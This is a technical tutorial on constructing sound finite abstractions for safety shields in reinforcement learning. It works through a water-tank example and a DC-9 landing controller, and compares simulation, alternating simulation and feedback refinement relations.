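# Building sound finite models of continuous environments for safety shields

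## A water tank: shields, safety games and finite models

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives a reward after each step and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. The procedure does not itself prevent the agent from trying dangerous actions, either during training or afterwards. A shield is a component added to prevent this. For each state of the environment, it determines which actions the agent may take without losing the guarantee of safety, and the agent chooses freely among them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea for learning agents from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. In this scheme, the shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses or replace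 an unsafe choice with a safe one afterwards, and both versions use the same underlying computation.

That computation has to look ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. By the time anything abnormal is measurable, braking no longer helps, so the shield has to forbid acceleration long before the edge. The computation must therefore determine, for each action, whether later events could force the car over the edge whatever the agent does in the meantime. An algorithm can do this by treating the agent and its environment as opponents in a game, provided the game has finitely many states. Most physical environments have infinitely many, because levels, speeds and positions vary continuously. They first need a finite abstraction, a model with finitely many states that each stand for a set of real ones (the concrete states). Most of the difficulty in shielding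 physical systems is in building that model and ensuring that a guarantee computed on it also holds for the real environment (the system).

### A tank with a slow valve

The smallest worked example in the 2017 paper is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Once a second, the agent decides whether the inflow valve is open or shut. Water leaves the tank at 0 to 1 litre per second. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and a shut valve lets in none. To limit wear, each new valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The energy used by the tank's heater depends on the water level in a way the designers do not know, and the agent's task is to learn a valve policy that keeps energy use low.

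The shield needs a model of how the water level can change, but not of the energy side. Alshiekh and colleagues wrote this model by hand from the flow limits above. An observer function $f: S \to L$ connects it to the environment by mapping each environment state in $S$ to a label in a smaller set $L$. Stating the safety requirement takes only three labels: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres, with the two outer ones forbidden. Predicting the level takes more, so the model divides the tank into a hundred one-litre bands. Band 4, for instance, contains every level from 4 litres up to but not including 5. The model omits the exact level within each band and everything to do with the heater. Omitting the heater is harmless only because it doesn't affect how fast water enters or leaves.

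The moves between bands follow from the flow limits. With the valve shut, the tank loses between 0 and 1 litre in a second, so a level in band 4 ends up between 3 litres and just under 5, in band 3 or 4. With the valve open, the net change is between 0 (1 litre in, 1 litre out) and +2 litres (2 litres in, nothing out), so band 4 leads to band 4, 5 or 6. The model records which moves are possible, but not how likely they are.

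### Solving the game on ten bands

A 10-litre tank with the same flows has ten bands, 0 to 9. As in the full tank, the lowest and highest bands are unsafe, and so is overflowing. In the safety game, the agent picks an action, the environment picks any successor that the model allows, and the agent loses if the play ever reaches an unsafe state. (In Alshiekh and colleagues' version, the environment moves first by announcing a level, which changes the bookkeeping but not the result.) The environment player stands for water consumption and mains pressure. These don't deliberately work against the agent, but a strategy that wins against every choice the model allows also wins against whichever of those choices occur.

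Without the three-second rule, the search starts by marking bands 0 and 9 as lost. It then checks for any other band in which neither action is certain to keep the level in bands 1 to 8. In band 1, shutting the valve could lower the level to band 0, but opening it leads to band 1, 2 or 3. In bands 7 and 8, opening the valve could raise the level to band 9 or over the rim, but shutting it is safe. Both actions are safe in bands 2 to 6. Since each of bands 1 to 8 has a safe action, the search stops without removing any more bands. The resulting shield allows only opening in band 1, either action in bands 2 to 6, and only shutting in bands 7 and 8.

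Because of the three-second rule, the level and valve position are not enough to define the state. Suppose the level is in band 2 and the valve is shut. If the valve has been shut for at least three seconds, the agent can open it and avoid the danger. If the agent shut it one second ago, it has to stay shut for two more seconds, in which the tank can lose two litres and end in band 0. The first state is therefore safe and the second is not, although the level and valve position are the same. To distinguish them, the model also needs a counter for the time left before the valve can switch. This gives six valve phases: open or shut, each with two seconds left, one second left, or free to switch. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a shield may need internal memory of the history to determine which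 actions are still allowed, and the valve counter is a very simple case of this.

The game has 60 states, one for each combination of ten bands and six phases, and 12 of them lie in the two unsafe bands. The table shows which bands remain in each phase as the search goes on.

| Valve phase | After marking unsafe bands | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut, 2 s to serve | 1–8 | 2–8 | 3–8 |
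| Shut, 1 s to serve | 1–8 | 2–8 | 2–8 |
| Shut, free | 1–8 | 1–8 | 1–8 |
| Open, 2 s to serve | 1–8 | 1–6 | 1–4 |
| Open, 1 s to serve | 1–8 | 1–6 | 1–6 |
| Open, free | 1–8 | 1–8 | 1–8 |

Round 1 removes the states from which the tank may become unsafe in the next second. While the valve has to stay shut, the level can fall from band 1 to band 0, so band 1 disappears from both waiting phases with a shut valve. While the valve has to stay open, the level can rise by two litres, so bands 7 and 8 disappear from the waiting phases with an open valve. In the free phases, some action always keeps the tank safe for the next second.

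In round 2 the losses spread to earlier states. Band 2 with two seconds to serve survived round 1 because the water can fall no further than band 1 in one second. But round 1 removed band 1 with one second to serve, so round 2 removes band 2 with two seconds to serve. For the same reason, it removes bands 5 and 6 from the phase in which the valve has just opened, since a second later the water may be in band 7 or 8 with the valve still stuck open.

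Round 3 removes nothing, so the procedure stops with 39 of the 60 states. The agent can avoid the unsafe bands forever from any of these states, and the shield allows exactly the actions whose possible outcomes are all among the 39. When the valve is open and free to switch, the agent must leave it open in bands 1 to 3, has a choice in bands 4 to 6, and must shut it in bands 7 and 8. When the valve is shut and free to switch, the agent must open it in band 1, has a choice in band 2, and must keep it shut from band 3 upwards. An open valve can let in six litres before the agent may shut it, which is a large share of the ten-litre tank.

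Alshiekh and colleagues model the 100-litre version the same way, as a game with 602 states: one for each combination of six phases and a hundred bands, one for all failures, and one for surprises, discussed below. Their shield keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve shut can drain 3 litres and the lower limit is 1. It keeps a shut valve shut above 93 litres, because three seconds with the valve open can add 6 litres and the upper limit is 99. Their program computed the shield in less than a second. They then ran two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, on a simulated tank whose energy use had several local minima. Both algorithms found an optimal policy with and without the shield, but needed far fewer training episodes with it. The simulated tank came from the same description as the model, so the experiment tested the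 speed of learning and could not have exposed a wrong model.

### One litre more than the model allows

Now suppose the model's only error is that it assumes the household draws at most 1 litre per second, when it can draw 2. The small tank holds 4.5 litres, which is in band 4, and its valve is open and free to switch. The agent shuts the valve. The shield allows this because, according to the model, the level will be at least 1.5 litres when the valve may open again.

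After one second the real level is 2.5 litres, which is in band 2. The shield fails at this step, although the level is still above the limit. The model has no move from band 4 to band 2 in a single second, and round 2 removed the state of band 2 with two seconds to serve. After two seconds the level is 0.5 litres, below the limit, and a quarter of a second later the tank is dry.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, every observation that the model rules out, including such a jump, leads to a "paradise" state, which counts as won for the agent and from which the shield permits every action. If impossible moves counted as losses instead, the environment could win any game by making one, and no shield would ever exist. But this choice means that the shield stops restricting the agent as soon as the real environment does something the model rules out. Accordingly, their correctness proof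 shows that the play can reach an error of the specification only after it has reached an error of the abstraction.

The agent cannot reliably rescue the tank by breaking the valve rule and opening early, because at an inflow of 1 and an outflow of 2 litres per second the level sinks even with the valve open. For the same reason, putting the true outflow into the model yields no shield at all, rather than a more careful one. The environment can now lower the level by a litre every second whatever the agent does, so the procedure removes states until none are left. With those flows nobody can guarantee the safety of this tank, and the wrong outflow in the model had hidden that.

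Overestimating the household's draw is much less serious. If the household never draws more than half a litre per second, the shield computed with 1 litre per second remains safe but forbids some harmless actions. For example, it forbids shutting the valve at 3 litres, even though at least 1.5 litres would remain three seconds later.

The guarantee depends on the model containing every real behaviour. An engineer may be able to justify that for a tank with a rated pump and a pipe of known width, but in general it is a strong assumption. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that shielding methods typically assume the safety-relevant dynamics are known, a requirement "seldom met in practice". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), which shields an agent with a model learned from data, describes that model as inherently an approximation of the real world.

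### From bands to cells

Little in the tank depended on there being only one continuous quantity. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *UPPAAL COSHY*, a description of a software tool that computes shields, set out the construction for states with any number $k$ of continuous dimensions. They lay a rectangular grid over the state space. A cell $C$ is one box of the grid, and the shield treats all concrete states in the box alike. The user chooses a width $\gamma_i$ and an offset $\omega_i$ for each dimension $i$, and the cell with index $p = (p_1, \dots, p_k)$ contains the states $s = (s_1, \dots, s_k)$ for which, in every dimension $i$,

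$$p_i \le \frac{s_i - \omega_i}{\gamma_i} < p_i + 1.$$

Each cell excludes its upper bound, so every state $s$ belongs to exactly one cell, written $[s]$. The tank bands are the case $k = 1$, $\gamma = 1$, $\omega = 0$. Quantities that are already discrete, such as the valve counter, need no grid, and each cell has a single value of each.

Next come the moves. Let $R(s,a)$ be the set of states that the system can reach in one step when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, meaning those at which the probability density of the next state is above zero. The abstract transition rule is

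$$C \xrightarrow{a} C' \quad\text{if and only if}\quad R(s,a) \cap C' \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for some } s \in C.$$

In words, $C$ leads to $C'$ under $a$ if some state in $C$ can reach some state in $C'$ in one step. One state is enough. If a single corner of a large cell can slip into a neighbouring cell, the whole cell has a transition to that neighbour. Probability matters only through whether it is zero, so a one-in-a-million gust of wind weighs as much as an everyday breeze. (Shields that tolerate a small risk exist as well. The one that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues construct keeps the probability of a violation below a chosen threshold, and it has to do different bookkeeping for that.)

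Now let $\varphi$ be the set of safe concrete states, and let $\mathcal{C}^0_\varphi$ contain the cells that lie entirely inside $\varphi$. The safe cells are the largest set $\mathcal{C}_\varphi$ for which

$$\mathcal{C}_\varphi = \mathcal{C}^0_\varphi \cap \{\, C \mid \exists a.\ \forall C'.\ C \xrightarrow{a} C' \Rightarrow C' \in \mathcal{C}_\varphi \,\}.$$

This equation expresses the elimination procedure from the tank example. A cell is safe if it contains no unsafe state and some action leads only to safe cells. Because $\mathcal{C}_\varphi$ appears on both sides, more than one set can satisfy the equation (the empty set always does), so the definition specifies the largest. We find it by starting with all of $\mathcal{C}^0_\varphi$ and removing cells that fail the condition until none does. Every round except the last removes at least one cell, and there are finitely many cells,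 so the search ends.

The shield then allows, in each cell, the actions that cannot leave the safe cells:

$$\nu(C) = \{\, a \mid \forall C'.\ C \xrightarrow{a} C' \Rightarrow C' \in \mathcal{C}_\varphi \,\}.$$

On the real system, the shield looks up the cell that contains the current state and allows the actions listed for that cell, $\sigma(s) = \nu([s])$. Brorholt and colleagues state as a theorem that $\sigma$ keeps the system safe whenever $\nu$ keeps the finite model safe. Suppose the system is in state $s$, its cell $[s]$ is safe, and an allowed action $a$ takes it to state $s'$. By the transition rule, the model has an arrow for $a$ from $[s]$ to $[s']$. The shield allows $a$ only if every arrow for $a$ from $[s]$ ends in a safe cell, so $[s']$ is safe and $s'$ lies in $\varphi$. Every safe cell has at least one allowed action, so the same argument applies at every later step.

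This argument depends on the model containing an arrow for every real move and on the controller knowing which cell the state is in. When a sensor misreports the state, the second condition fails, and we need to relate the model to the system more carefully than by cell membership alone.

### Soundness and permissiveness

An abstraction is sound if every shield that is safe on it is also safe on the system. The proof above shows what guarantees this. Soundness doesn't determine how much freedom a shield leaves the agent, which is a matter of degree. A shield is permissive if it forbids few actions and conservative if it forbids many. A safe shield can be very conservative, for example by never letting a car leave the garage.

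For soundness, the two ingredients of the safe-cell equation have to err in opposite directions. The transition relation should be an overapproximation, containing everything the system can do and perhaps more. Because the equation requires every transition under the chosen action to lead to a safe cell, an extra transition can shrink the set of safe cells but never enlarge it. A missing transition can leave a cell in the set from which the real system escapes, as happened with the leaking tank, where the transition from band 4 to band 2 was missing.

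The safe set may leave out safe states but must not include unsafe ones. A cell that straddles the boundary of $\varphi$ contains both, and the shield cannot distinguish them because it works only with whole cells. A cell therefore belongs to $\mathcal{C}^0_\varphi$ only if all of it lies in $\varphi$, which excludes some safe states along the boundary. If a cell counted as safe because most of it is, or because its centre is, the system could be in an unsafe state while the model classified it as safe.

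Both of these precautions make the shield less permissive, sometimes to the point where it permits nothing. Suppose the small tank keeps the same flows, limits and valve rule, but the cells are two litres wide. The cells from 0 to 2 and from 8 to 10 litres both contain unsafe levels, which leaves three usable cells: 2 to 4, 4 to 6 and 6 to 8. In the model, the level may fall by one cell in each second the valve is shut and rise by one cell in each second it is open. Since a switch commits the agent to three seconds, the level can move by three cells, which is enough to reach an unsafe cell from any starting cell. Running the elimination on the 18 states (three cells, six phases) removes all of them within five rounds. The coarse model is sound, but the only shield it supports forbids everything, whereas one-litre cells left 39 safe states for the same tank.

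The two-litre model allows sequences of moves that the tank cannot make, called spurious transition sequences. In the model, the level can fall from the cell 4–6 to the cell 2–4 in one second, and to the cell 0–2 in the next. Each move is possible from some level in its starting cell, but the sequence is impossible because a tank with at least 4 litres still has at least 2 litres two seconds later. The model allows it because it records only the cell, not the level within it, so every step has to allow for the worst level in the cell.

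A shield described as "most permissive" or "minimally interfering" is so only relative to its finite model. Each model has a single most permissive shield because, if two sets of cells both meet the safe-cell condition, so does their union. There is therefore one largest set, and the shield built on it allows the most actions. With two-litre cells, that shield forbids every action. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes least among the shields that are safe on all environments that fit the abstraction. For any action the shield forbids, they construct an environment in which every move the abstraction allows has positive probability. In that environment, the forbidden action leads to a violation with positive probability, no matter what the agent does later. The real tank may be much safer than the constructed environment, but a shield based only on the model cannot distinguish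 between them.

A sound and permissive shield therefore needs a transition relation that contains every real move and as few others as possible. For the tank, one line of arithmetic per valve position computes this relation exactly. In general, computing it means deciding whether any of the infinitely many states in one cell can reach any state in another. Brorholt and colleagues point out that no algorithm can always decide this for systems that mix differential equations with sudden jumps. One can compute an overestimate and accept spurious transitions, or simulate the system from sample points in each cell and record where it goes. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) takes the second approach. Samples can miss a move, so the resulting relation may omit real transitions. The paper acknowledges that the safety theorem then no longer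 applies, and it relies on statistical tests of the finished shield instead.

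## An aircraft landing with sensor error: the relation that makes a shield sound

Suppose an aircraft on final approach is 10.10 metres above the runway, its altimeter is accurate to within 5 centimetres, and the grid has a cell boundary at 10.13 metres. The altimeter reading may fall in the cell below the boundary or the one above it. The soundness proof for the water tank assumed that the shield always looks up the right cell, so it does not cover this case. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, compute a landing controller for a DC-9 airliner with sensor errors of this kind. Their guarantee depends on a condition that links the abstraction's cells to the aircraft's states, and the same condition makes a shield sound.

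Let $Q$ be a relation between concrete states and cells. The pair $(s, C)$ belongs to $Q$ if the shield may read cell $C$ when the system is in state $s$, and $Q(s)$ is the set of all such cells. For the tank, $Q(s)$ contained only the cell $[s]$, but for the aircraft at 10.10 metres it contains at least two cells. We still need to decide how the moves from $s$ and the moves from $C$ have to correspond.

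### Why matching every move is not enough

The oldest candidate is simulation, which Robin Milner introduced in 1971 for comparing programs. An abstraction simulates a system if it can match every move the system makes:

$$\forall (s,C)\in Q\quad \forall s' \text{ with } s\to s'\quad \exists C' \text{ with } C\to C':\quad (s',C')\in Q.$$

*Alternating Refinement Relations* (Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, 1998) describes this as a game. An antagonist makes a move in the system, and a protagonist must answer with a matching move in the abstraction. If the protagonist can always answer, every run of the system has a counterpart in the abstraction. So if no run of the abstraction reaches an unsafe state, no run of the system does either. That is enough for checking a finished design, where no choices remain.

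Simulation is not enough for a safety game. Take a machine that is either running or broken. The agent's only action is to wait, and chance decides whether the machine keeps running or breaks. Once broken, it stays broken. The abstraction has the same two states, but while the machine is running the agent can choose "keep", which leads only to running, or "break", which leads only to broken. Every move of the real machine has a match in the abstraction, with "keep" matching the move to running and "break" the move to broken. The abstraction therefore simulates the machine, and the agent wins the safety game on the abstraction by always choosing "keep". No agent can guarantee safety on the real machine, because the choice that the abstraction gives the agent belongs to the environment.

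Alur and colleagues found the same problem in the design of multi-component systems. Under ordinary simulation, a component can appear to meet its specification by constraining its environment, for instance by refusing certain inputs.

### Alternating simulation

Their remedy keeps the two kinds of choice apart by splitting each round of the matching game into four steps. Applied to an agent and its environment, the steps are as follows. The antagonist picks an action $\hat a$ in the abstraction. The protagonist answers with an action $a$ in the system. The antagonist then picks an outcome of $a$ in the system, and the protagonist has to find an outcome of $\hat a$ in the abstraction that corresponds to it. With $A(s)$ and $A(C)$ for the actions available in a state and in a cell, and $R(s,a)$ again for the states the system can reach in one step, $Q$ is an alternating simulation relation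 if

$$\forall (s,C)\in Q\quad \forall \hat a\in A(C)\quad \exists a\in A(s)\quad \forall s'\in R(s,a)\quad \exists C':\quad C\xrightarrow{\hat a}C' \ \text{ and }\ (s',C')\in Q.$$

For each action the agent can take in the abstraction, the relation requires an action in the system whose every outcome corresponds to an outcome of the abstract action. The running machine fails this test. The antagonist picks "keep", and the protagonist can only respond by waiting. The antagonist then lets the machine break, but "keep" has no outcome that corresponds to a broken machine.

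Alternating simulation guarantees that a winning strategy on the abstraction can be turned into one on the system. *Memoryless concretization relation* (Calbert, Mattenet et al., 2024) proves this by induction along a run. At each step, some real action matches the abstract one, and after the system moves, some abstract outcome corresponds to the new state, so the pair of concrete and abstract states stays in $Q$.

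The resulting controller can be awkward to build, however. Because the matching action may differ from state to state within a cell, the controller needs the exact state. It may also have to run the abstraction alongside the system to track the current abstract state. Reissig and colleagues note that an abstraction can have millions of states and billions of transitions, and that a controller containing all of it often needs too many resources to be practical.

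### Feedback refinement

Their own relation removes both of the existential choices. $Q$ is a feedback refinement relation if every concrete state has at least one cell and

$$\forall (s,C)\in Q\quad \forall a\in A(C):\quad a\in A(s)\ \text{ and }\ \forall s'\in R(s,a)\quad \forall C'\in Q(s'):\quad C\xrightarrow{a}C'.$$

In words, every action available in a cell of the abstraction is also available in every state that cell may stand for. When the system takes that action, the abstraction has an arrow to every cell that the shield might read afterwards. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (Meyer, Girard and Witrant, 2017) describes feedback refinement as a special case of alternating simulation. This follows from the formulas, where the protagonist answers $a$ with $a$ itself and any cell of the new state can serve as the final reply.

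The condition needs the clause about available actions. If the system cannot carry out $a$ in state $s$, then $R(s,a)$ is empty and the requirement on outcomes holds trivially. Without the clause, the abstraction could therefore list an impossible action as safe.

For an ordinary grid, where each state belongs to one cell, the rest of the condition requires an arrow for every real move. The transition rule used for the tank produces the smallest set of arrows that meets this requirement. Reissig and colleagues also show that, under a mild technical condition, if some finite model solves a control problem through a feedback refinement relation, then a model whose abstract states are cells (sets of concrete states) solves it too, although the cells may have to overlap.

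The formula requires an arrow to every cell that contains the new state because cells can overlap. Alternating simulation requires an arrow to only one of them. Suppose an action leads to a state that lies in two overlapping cells, and the search for safe cells has kept one and removed the other. An arrow to the kept cell is enough for alternating simulation, so a shield built on that abstraction may permit the action. If the sensor then reports the removed cell, the shield has no action left to allow.

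Reissig and colleagues give an example of a related difficulty, in which one concrete state belongs to two cells and the abstract controller uses a different action in each. In the abstraction, each predecessor leads to only one of the two cells, so the current cell carries information about where the run came from. The concrete state lacks this information, so a controller that sees only the current state cannot determine which action to use, even though both models use the same actions.

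### The soundness proof

As before, a cell may count as safe only if every state it may stand for is safe. In terms of $Q$:

$$C\in\mathcal{C}^0_\varphi\quad\Rightarrow\quad \{\,s \mid (s,C)\in Q\,\}\subseteq\varphi.$$

*Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers* (Meyer, Rungger and colleagues, 2017) states this condition for action-cell pairs, so that a safety requirement can also rule out an action in only some states.

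The proof follows the earlier one for grids, with the safe cells and the shield $\nu$ defined as before, except that the shield may now read any cell in $Q(s)$. At step $t$ the system is in state $s_t$, the shield reads some cell $C_t\in Q(s_t)$, and the agent takes an action $a_t\in\nu(C_t)$. We claim that $C_t$ is a safe cell at every step.

At step 0 this holds by assumption, because the agent starts only if the first reading is a safe cell. Suppose it holds at step $t$, so that $\nu(C_t)$ is not empty. Since $a_t$ is available in the abstraction at $C_t$, the system can carry it out in $s_t$ and arrives in some state $s_{t+1}\in R(s_t,a_t)$. The shield reads some cell $C_{t+1}\in Q(s_{t+1})$. By the definition of feedback refinement, the abstraction has an arrow for $a_t$ from $C_t$ to $C_{t+1}$. Every such arrow ends in a safe cell, because $\nu$ allows $a_t$ only under that condition.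 So $C_{t+1}$ is safe, and by induction the claim holds for all $t$. Since $s_t$ is one of the states that $C_t$ may stand for, and a safe cell stands only for safe states, $s_t\in\varphi$ at every step.

The proof requires only that the reading is one of the cells in $Q(s_t)$, so it doesn't depend on knowing the exact state or on the reading being the "right" cell. If the sensor's error exceeds the bound built into $Q$, the guarantee fails, just as it did when the household drew more water than the tank's model allowed.

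Meyer, Rungger and colleagues use this result to build something very close to a shield. They solve the safety game, keep every safe action in each cell, and then choose among those actions by a cost such as energy use or the number of switches, where a learning agent would choose by reward. They simulated a heating and ventilation system and a cart balancing a pole, and varied how heavily the choice of action discounted future costs. The best setting changed the long-run cost by a factor of up to 50 compared with the values proposed in earlier work, and the safety guarantee held throughout.

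### Two states in one cell

Suppose a cell $C$ contains two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and only action $a$ is safe in $s_1$ while only action $b$ is safe in $s_2$. No action is safe in both states, so a shield that works from cells alone has no action it can safely allow in $C$, even though each state has a safe one.

| | Action $a$ | Action $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| State $s_1$ | stays in $s_1$ | goes to an unsafe state |
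| State $s_2$ | goes to an unsafe state | stays in $s_2$ |
| Cell $C$ under feedback refinement | may stay or become unsafe | may stay or become unsafe |

An alternating simulation can give the abstraction a single action, "hold", that leads from $C$ back to $C$. The cell is safe, and a controller that knows the exact state can stay there forever by matching "hold" with $a$ in $s_1$ and with $b$ in $s_2$. Feedback refinement, however, requires one common action for the whole cell. Each of the two actions then needs an arrow to the unsafe cell because it fails in one of the two states, so the safety game removes $C$.

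That verdict is correct for a controller that reads only the cell. If it has only $C$ to go on, either action may be fatal. Reissig and colleagues make the point with a similar three-state system, in which two states share a cell and respond oppositely to the two inputs. A grid fine enough to separate $s_1$ from $s_2$ would let the controller choose a safe action in each. The satellite example later covers the drawbacks of coarse grids.

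A shield has to accept or reject the specific command a learning agent proposes, such as opening a valve or setting the thrust to 32,000 newtons. Feedback refinement suits this task because the actions in the game are the agent's own commands, so the shield can look up the proposed command in a table. Under alternating simulation, the table would contain entries such as "hold", which agents don't propose.

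One could still build a shield that way, by allowing in each state every command that matches some allowed abstract action. Calbert, Mattenet and colleagues call this set of commands the maximal interface. Such a shield can be more permissive, since it would allow $a$ in $s_1$, where the cell-based shield allows nothing. But it needs the exact state and has to determine the matches while the system is running. Calbert and colleagues' memoryless concretization relation is a compromise. It lets the command vary within a cell but does not require the controller to run the abstraction alongside the system. If the cells do not overlap, the relation coincides with alternating simulation.

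### Why no weaker condition will do

Feedback refinement is a sufficient condition, and Reissig and colleagues prove that it is also necessary for controllers that read only cells. Suppose that any controller designed on the abstraction, for whatever purpose, can be connected to the real system through $Q$, and that it could also have produced on the abstraction every sequence of actions and cells it produces on the real system. Then $Q$ is a feedback refinement relation.

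The proof shows that any gap in the relation gives a counterexample. Suppose action $a$ can take the system from $s$ to $s'$, where $C$ is a cell of $s$ and $C'$ is a cell of $s'$. Suppose also that $a$ is available in $C$ in the abstraction, but the abstraction has no transition from $C$ to $C'$ under $a$. Consider the controller that allows every action available in the abstraction. This controller can read $C$, choose $a$ and then read $C'$ when connected to the system, but it can never produce that sequence on the abstraction, which contradicts the assumption.

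The theorem concerns all controllers, so a particular shield may still work with a defective abstraction. If the missing arrow would have ended in a safe cell, its absence changes nothing in the safety game. The theorem shows that no weaker condition protects every controller, and an engineer wants that protection if the safety requirement may change after the model is built.

In *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control*, Calbert, Girard and Jungers (2024) write that, to their knowledge, feedback refinement was previously the only relation with such a two-way result. They prove similar equivalences for several other relations, each corresponding to a particular controller layout. On this view, an engineer can choose the relation based on what the controller will be able to observe and compute.

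### The landing

The DC-9 model has three state variables: speed $v$, flight path angle $\gamma$ (the angle between the direction of flight and the horizontal) and altitude $h$. The controller sets the thrust $T$ and the angle of attack $\alpha$, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. With mass $m$ (60 tonnes), gravity $g$, drag $D$ and lift $L$, the equations of motion are

$$\dot v=\frac{T\cos\alpha-D(\alpha,v)-mg\sin\gamma}{m},\qquad \dot\gamma=\frac{T\sin\alpha+L(\alpha,v)-mg\cos\gamma}{mv},\qquad \dot h=v\sin\gamma.$$

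The aircraft starts at an altitude of 55 metres, flying at 80 to 82 metres per second and descending at an angle of 1 to 2 degrees. It must descend to 2.5 metres or less, reaching that altitude at a speed between 63 and 75 metres per second and sinking at less than 0.91 metres per second, while staying within the ranges in the table. Reissig and colleagues divide each range into 210 intervals, which makes about 9.3 million cells. The cell widths in the table assume equal intervals.

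| Quantity | Permitted range | Cell width | Sensor error | Width of the enlarged cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 58 to 83 m/s | 0.119 m/s | ±0.0125 m/s | 0.144 m/s |
| Flight path angle | −3° to 0° | 0.0143° | ±0.0025° | 0.0193° |
| Altitude | 0 to 56 m | 0.267 m | ±0.05 m | 0.367 m |

The last column shows how they account for the sensor error. They replace each cell with the set of all states that the instruments might place in it, which is the original box widened on every side by the maximum error. Neighbouring boxes now overlap. The altitude interval from 9.87 to 10.13 metres grows to 9.82 to 10.18, and the one above it now starts at 10.08. An aircraft at 10.10 metres belongs to both, so the cell chosen from the altimeter reading always contains the true state, which is all the soundness proof requires. Near a corner of the original grid, a state can belong to up to eight cells.

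Widening gives each box about 2.2 times its original volume, so it covers more states and tends to have more successors. Every box at the edge of the permitted region also extends slightly beyond it and therefore contains forbidden states. The condition on safe cells excludes these boxes, which removes the outermost layer of the grid, about 262,000 cells or nearly 3 per cent.

The actuators have errors too. The thrust may be off by up to 5,000 newtons and the angle of attack by up to a quarter of a degree. These errors change where the aircraft goes, so the moves $R(s,a)$ have to include the outcome of every thrust and angle within these errors of the commanded values.

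Sensor error has to go into $Q$, where one state has several possible readings and the chosen action must be right for each of them. Treating it in the same way, by adding it to the outcome of each move and leaving the cells alone, can fail, as Reissig and colleagues show with a four-state example. Two states, $b$ and $c$, look alike to the sensor. Action 1 leads from $b$ to the goal but leaves the system in $c$ if it is already there, and from $c$ the right action is 0. If the error is added to the moves, a reading of $b$ in the model means that the system is in $b$, so a controller that uses action 1 for $b$ and action 0 for $c$ solves the problem in the model. In reality the system may be in $c$ while the sensor keeps reporting $b$. The controller then chooses action 1 every time, and the system never reaches the goal. For the same reason, Reissig and colleagues conclude that any method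 that assigns every state to a single cell is bound to lack robustness against measurement error.

The controller chooses between two thrust settings and ten angles of attack, which gives 20 actions. Computing the transitions, by a method that the next section explains with a vehicle example, took 674 seconds on an Intel Xeon processor and produced about 9.38 billion of them, or roughly fifty possible successors for each cell and action. Solving the game took another 26 seconds. The resulting controller only has to store a table from cells to actions, whereas one derived from an alternating simulation might have had to store the transitions too.

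Reissig and colleagues computed a landing controller, not a shield. The controller's task is a reach-avoid task, meaning the aircraft must reach the target and stay out of the forbidden region until then. A controller for this task can choose one good action per cell, while a shield keeps every action that is still safe. The relation works for both purposes because the theorems place no restriction on the task.

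A shield for landing would, however, have to treat an acceptable touchdown as the end of the game. In a pure safety game, the aircraft would have to stay within the permitted ranges forever. Those ranges exclude climbing, so it could avoid sinking through the floor of the region only by flying exactly level, which actuator errors make impossible.

### When the abstraction loses nothing

Under a feedback refinement relation, a strategy that is safe in the abstraction is also safe in the system. But failure in the abstraction does not imply failure in the system, because spurious transitions alone can make the game remove a cell. The implication does hold if each model can match the other's transitions, which makes the relation a bisimulation. For a grid on which both models use the same actions, this requires that whenever the abstraction has a transition from $C$ to $C'$ under $a$, every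 state in $C$ can reach some state in $C'$ under $a$. Each cell must also lie entirely inside or entirely outside the safe set.

Under these conditions, no strategy can keep the real system safe once it is in a cell that the game removes. The proof is by induction over the rounds. The cells removed at the start contain only unsafe states. A cell removed later has, for each action, an arrow to a cell already removed, and by the two-way matching the environment can follow that arrow from any state in the cell. The shield is therefore the most permissive one for the real system as well as for its model.

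The small water tank with one-litre bands is such a case, if the flows can reach their limits. With the valve shut, a level $x$ in band 4 can end up anywhere from $x-1$ to $x$, and that interval always touches both band 3 and band 4. With the valve open, the interval from $x$ to $x+2$ always touches bands 4, 5 and 6. The tank can therefore make every move in the model from every level in the band, so the 39 safe states are exactly right and a finer grid would add no safe actions. With two-litre cells the matching fails, because the model has an arrow from the cell 4–6 to the cell 2–4 with the valve shut, but a tank at 5.5 litres cannot get there in one second.

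Exact bisimulations with finitely many cells are rare for continuous systems. Stable systems often have a weaker version, called an approximate bisimulation, in which matched states need only stay within some distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. The relevant kind of stability is incremental stability, which means that two trajectories that receive the same actions draw closer together, wherever they started. For example, if two identical rooms start at different temperatures and receive the same heating, the difference between their temperatures fades.

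Suppose there are no disturbances, and the distance between any two trajectories shrinks by a factor $\lambda<1$ in each control period. The model uses the points of a grid as its states and rounds the outcome of each action to a nearby grid point, which adds an error of at most $\eta$. If system and model are at most $\varepsilon$ apart before a period, they are at most $\lambda\varepsilon+\eta$ apart after it. This is no more than $\varepsilon$ provided that

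$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{\eta}{1-\lambda}.$$

If the difference halves in each period and rounding adds at most 0.1 degrees, the two temperatures stay within 0.2 degrees of each other. Each grid point has a single successor for each action instead of a spread of possible successors.

To obtain a sound result, the designer solves the game with the safe set shrunk by $\varepsilon$ on all sides. The shrunken game still has a solution if some strategy with the same actions can keep the real system safe with a margin of $2\varepsilon$, because the two-way matching gives that strategy a counterpart that keeps the model at least $\varepsilon$ inside the boundary. A fine enough grid makes $\eta$, and therefore the margin, as small as desired.

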